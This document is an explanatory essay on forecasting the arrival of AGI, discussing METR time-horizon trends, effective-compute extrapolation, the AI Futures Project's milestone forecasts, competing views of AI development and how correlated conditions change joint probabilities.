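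In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reported on a newer survey about methods, in which 76 per cent of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Someone can hold this view and still expect AGI soon. Sutskever would probably agree with the majority, but his range begins in 2030.

Forecasting sites must specify in advance what will settle a question. Metaculus has long had one question about "weakly general" AI and another about general AI. The weaker system must pass a text-based Turing test (a conversation in which judges can't tell it from a person), resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. The stronger one must pass a longer, more adversarial Turing test, answer exam questions in many fields, solve programming problems and assemble a detailed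 model car from written instructions. Legg's minimal AGI doesn't have to do physical tasks like assembling the car, so he could be right about 2027 even if the stronger Metaculus question stayed open for years.

These criteria are much easier to check than Legg's, but a developer could satisfy the weaker question with a system that can't do a job, and a company that aimed at the stronger one would have to spend money on assembling toys. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* lists other things that people may mean by a timeline, including the time until AI does all the AI research, the time until AI changes the physical world, and the time until human decisions no longer matter. A forecast of one of these dates can be correct even if the others are decades away.

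### What the task-length trend assumes

Many forecasts extrapolate a measure from METR, which times skilled people on a set of tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long a task takes people when the model succeeds at it half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, still largely on software tasks.

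The forecasts depend heavily on the assumed doubling time. The table starts from 27 hours, the longest horizon of any public model in November 2026.

| Length of task | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | October 2028 | July 2030 |

Each of these becomes a date for AGI only once someone decides which length of task counts. METR (2026) warned in January that speculating about horizons of months or years is fraught. Its tasks were self-contained, while most projects that take people months require them to work with others. It was unclear whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year job alone or would need as much feedback from a manager as a person does. There is also a good argument that an AGI would have an infinite horizon, because no task that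 people can finish would be too long for it. If so, the doublings must eventually get faster, since steady doubling never reaches infinity, and the forecast depends heavily on when that happens.

Task lengths are also least certain for the long tasks. In another January post, METR (2026) reported that it had measured how long people took on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. o3 was already past that easy stretch in 2025, so the stretch can't explain the fast growth since then, but it does make the older part of the trend a poor guide.

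Even people close to the data have trouble forecasting AI capabilities. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, a new Claude model reached about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. By November the figure was 27 hours. METR had changed its tasks, so the comparison is rough, but her original forecast now looks quite good.

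### Benchmarks and real research

A forecast for AGI also has to assume that progress on tasks with checkable answers carries over to work that requires judgement. METR tested this by having models design new evaluations for AI. Its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

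Data from inside AI companies also differ from estimates based on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that AI completes 80 per cent of real research tasks that are about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. The benchmark estimates are 41 and 33 times as long. This partly reflects METR's use of generally skilled programmers to time tasks, since an expert in the field can be up to ten times as fast. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80 per cent figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

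The picture is different at lower success rates, which OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports for its own agents.

| Human time for the task | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, doubling the length of a task lowered the success rate by 11 percentage points. If that pattern continues for longer tasks, agents would complete about 24 per cent of tasks that take 8 to 16 hours, roughly their success rate in March on tasks of 2 to 4 hours. The length of task that agents complete at that rate would then have doubled twice in seven months, almost exactly METR's pace. This is a rough calculation, and researchers may have given agents different kinds of work as the agents improved. But it suggests that Naam and METR could both be right, with AI getting better quickly at sometimes finishing long tasks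 and more slowly at finishing short ones reliably.

The success rate that matters depends on the goal. A researcher who can check an answer in a minute benefits from an agent that succeeds half the time. A company that wants AI to do research without people needs it to succeed at long tasks nearly every time, or at least to detect when it has failed.

### What the computing trend assumes

Genewein and colleagues extrapolate what they call effective compute, which combines the amount of computing power with how efficiently AI software uses it. Each year, the computing power a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 1.5, spending on it has grown by a factor of about 2.5, and better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about 3. Multiplying these gives yearly growth of 11.25 times, which they round down to 10. At that rate, effective compute would grow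 10 billion times in ten years.

Each factor can change for its own reasons. The table shows what would happen over five years if spending stopped growing, or if algorithms improved sixfold a year, the rate Ho and colleagues estimated for recent models.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| All three trends continue | 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25 | 180,000 times |
| Spending stays level | 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 | 1,800 times |
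| Algorithms improve sixfold | 1.5 × 2.5 × 6 = 22.5 | 5.8 million times |

The highest result is about 3,000 times the lowest, and a date for AGI would require a further assumption about how capability responds to effective compute. Genewein and colleagues think that exponential growth in effective compute could produce anything from linear to exponential growth in capability. The trend does support a more modest forecast that doesn't depend on anyone building AGI. If spending stays level, the cost of running today's AI should fall at least fourfold a year, so work that costs $1 billion in computing now would cost about $15,000 in eight years.

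### Automated research in 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published AI 2027, a scenario in which a leading company automates its own research and soon has superintelligence. The group has since revised its forecasts repeatedly, using narrower milestones than AGI. One, the Automated Coder, is reached when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Another, the Superhuman AI Researcher, is reached when a company would rather rely on AI alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI.

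Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, originally expected the Automated Coder in late 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that he moved his median to mid-2028 in April. One reason was that a new Claude model impressed him so much that he lowered his estimate of the 80 per cent time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one. The evidence changed both his forecast of when an Automated Coder would arrive and his view of how capable a system must be to count as one.

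In August the group added a method that doesn't use time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) extrapolates how many times faster AI makes programmers, minus 1 so that no help counts as zero. Kokotajlo's best guess was that AI had doubled programmers' speed, that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. If it doubled every ten months instead, the date would be early 2030.

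Their overall forecasts, which also drew on other methods, varied much more. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland gave a 10 per cent chance that the Automated Coder would arrive after October 2070. Their medians spanned more than two years even though they used the same model and definition, so clearer targets don't remove all disagreement.

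Then METR reported that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August even Kokotajlo's forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance of so large an effect by November. All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and their simplest extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Their estimates of the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 range from 35 to 65 per cent. The most confident forecaster thus gives something close to superintelligence the same chance by then that Legg gives minimal AGI.

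The update relies heavily on one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Naam mentions an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Most people who worry about extreme risks from AI still expect them in a few years rather than a few months, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

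### Four views of what is coming

Behind the dates are different pictures of how AI will develop. Each depends on one assumption more than the rest.

| View | Assumption that matters most | Evidence for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm's general system pulls away | AI speeds up research at the leading firm much more than at its rivals | Progress at Anthropic roughly doubled, mostly because of AI | OpenAI or Google shows the same acceleration within a few months |
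| Several general systems arrive together | Rivals copy or rediscover each advance before the leader can build on it | The leading firms' released models were probably only weeks apart in late 2026 | One firm's system does valuable work that no rival can match for a year |
| Specialised or adaptable systems dominate | Excellence in one field takes training that doesn't carry over to others | Specialised models still lead in weather forecasting and protein structure | A general model overtakes them without separate training for each field |
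| AI is a "normal technology" | Organisations change slowly, however capable AI becomes | Industries have taken decades to reorganise around earlier technologies | Hospitals, courts and banks hand over whole jobs within a year or two of AI being able to do them |

A forecast that research will be automated in 2027 does not imply that one firm will pull ahead of the others. Lifland and colleagues warn that China could probably steal the method for training a Superhuman AI Researcher, and perhaps the model itself. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI reports strong progress towards its own AI researcher, which it wants by March 2028. If several firms automate their research in the same year, AI 2027 could correctly predict the pace of progress but be wrong about one firm's lead.

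The view that several systems will arrive together doesn't depend on a particular date, and Sutskever holds it even though his forecast spans 15 years. The view is more plausible if progress is slower, because a short lead then gives a company less of an advantage.

The view that specialised or adaptable systems will dominate combines two ideas that could conflict. Sutskever expects firms to occupy separate niches and thinks there could be many narrow superintelligences. Goldfeder and colleagues want AI that learns new tasks very quickly, which would make niches cheaper to enter and harder to defend. OpenAI's figures offer some support for specialisation, since its agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If specialised systems dominate, forecasts may need a separate date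 for each field instead of a single date for AGI.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades. As Genewein and colleagues describe this view, AGI's effects could be profound, but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and slow enough for societies to adapt. People who hold this view pay less attention to tests. Hanania writes in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* that they prefer market indicators, while those who expect AI to transform or destroy the world listen to people in the industry. But markets can be slow to reflect a new ability, and people in the industry have reasons to exaggerate.

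AI companies are the hardest case for the "normal technology" view. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October, 62 per cent more than in September. Hospitals won't adopt AI at that rate, but AI could transform AI research first, and hospitals would then be adapting slowly to a technology that was changing very fast.

Some of these views can be true together. Several firms could build general systems in 2028, and the rest of the economy could take 30 years to reorganise around them. The probabilities someone assigns to the views therefore need not add up to 100 per cent.

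### Multiplying the conditions

Suppose someone gives a 70 per cent chance to each of five conditions for a single company's success: that AGI has a usable definition, that abilities improve together, that general models have an advantage over specialised ones, that the result is one system, and that one firm can win and keep a lead. The chance that all five hold would be 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent, but only if the conditions were independent.

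But they aren't independent. If one underlying ability governs performance on most tasks, abilities will tend to improve together, general models will tend to beat specialists, and people will find it easier to agree on what to measure. Suppose there is an even chance that the world is like this, in which case each condition has a 90 per cent chance of holding, and that otherwise each has a 50 per cent chance. Each condition still has a 70 per cent chance overall, but the chance that all five hold is:

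½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.5⁵ = 0.31

That is almost twice the first answer, although no single condition has become more likely. If all five conditions always held or failed together, the answer would be 70 per cent.

Some connections could work the other way. For instance, a simple general method that improved every ability at once might also be easy to copy, making it harder for one firm to keep a lead. A forecaster should therefore ask how likely each condition is if the previous ones hold. In the example, learning that abilities improve together would raise the chance of the favourable world from 50 to 64 per cent, and the chance of each remaining condition from 70 to 76 per cent.
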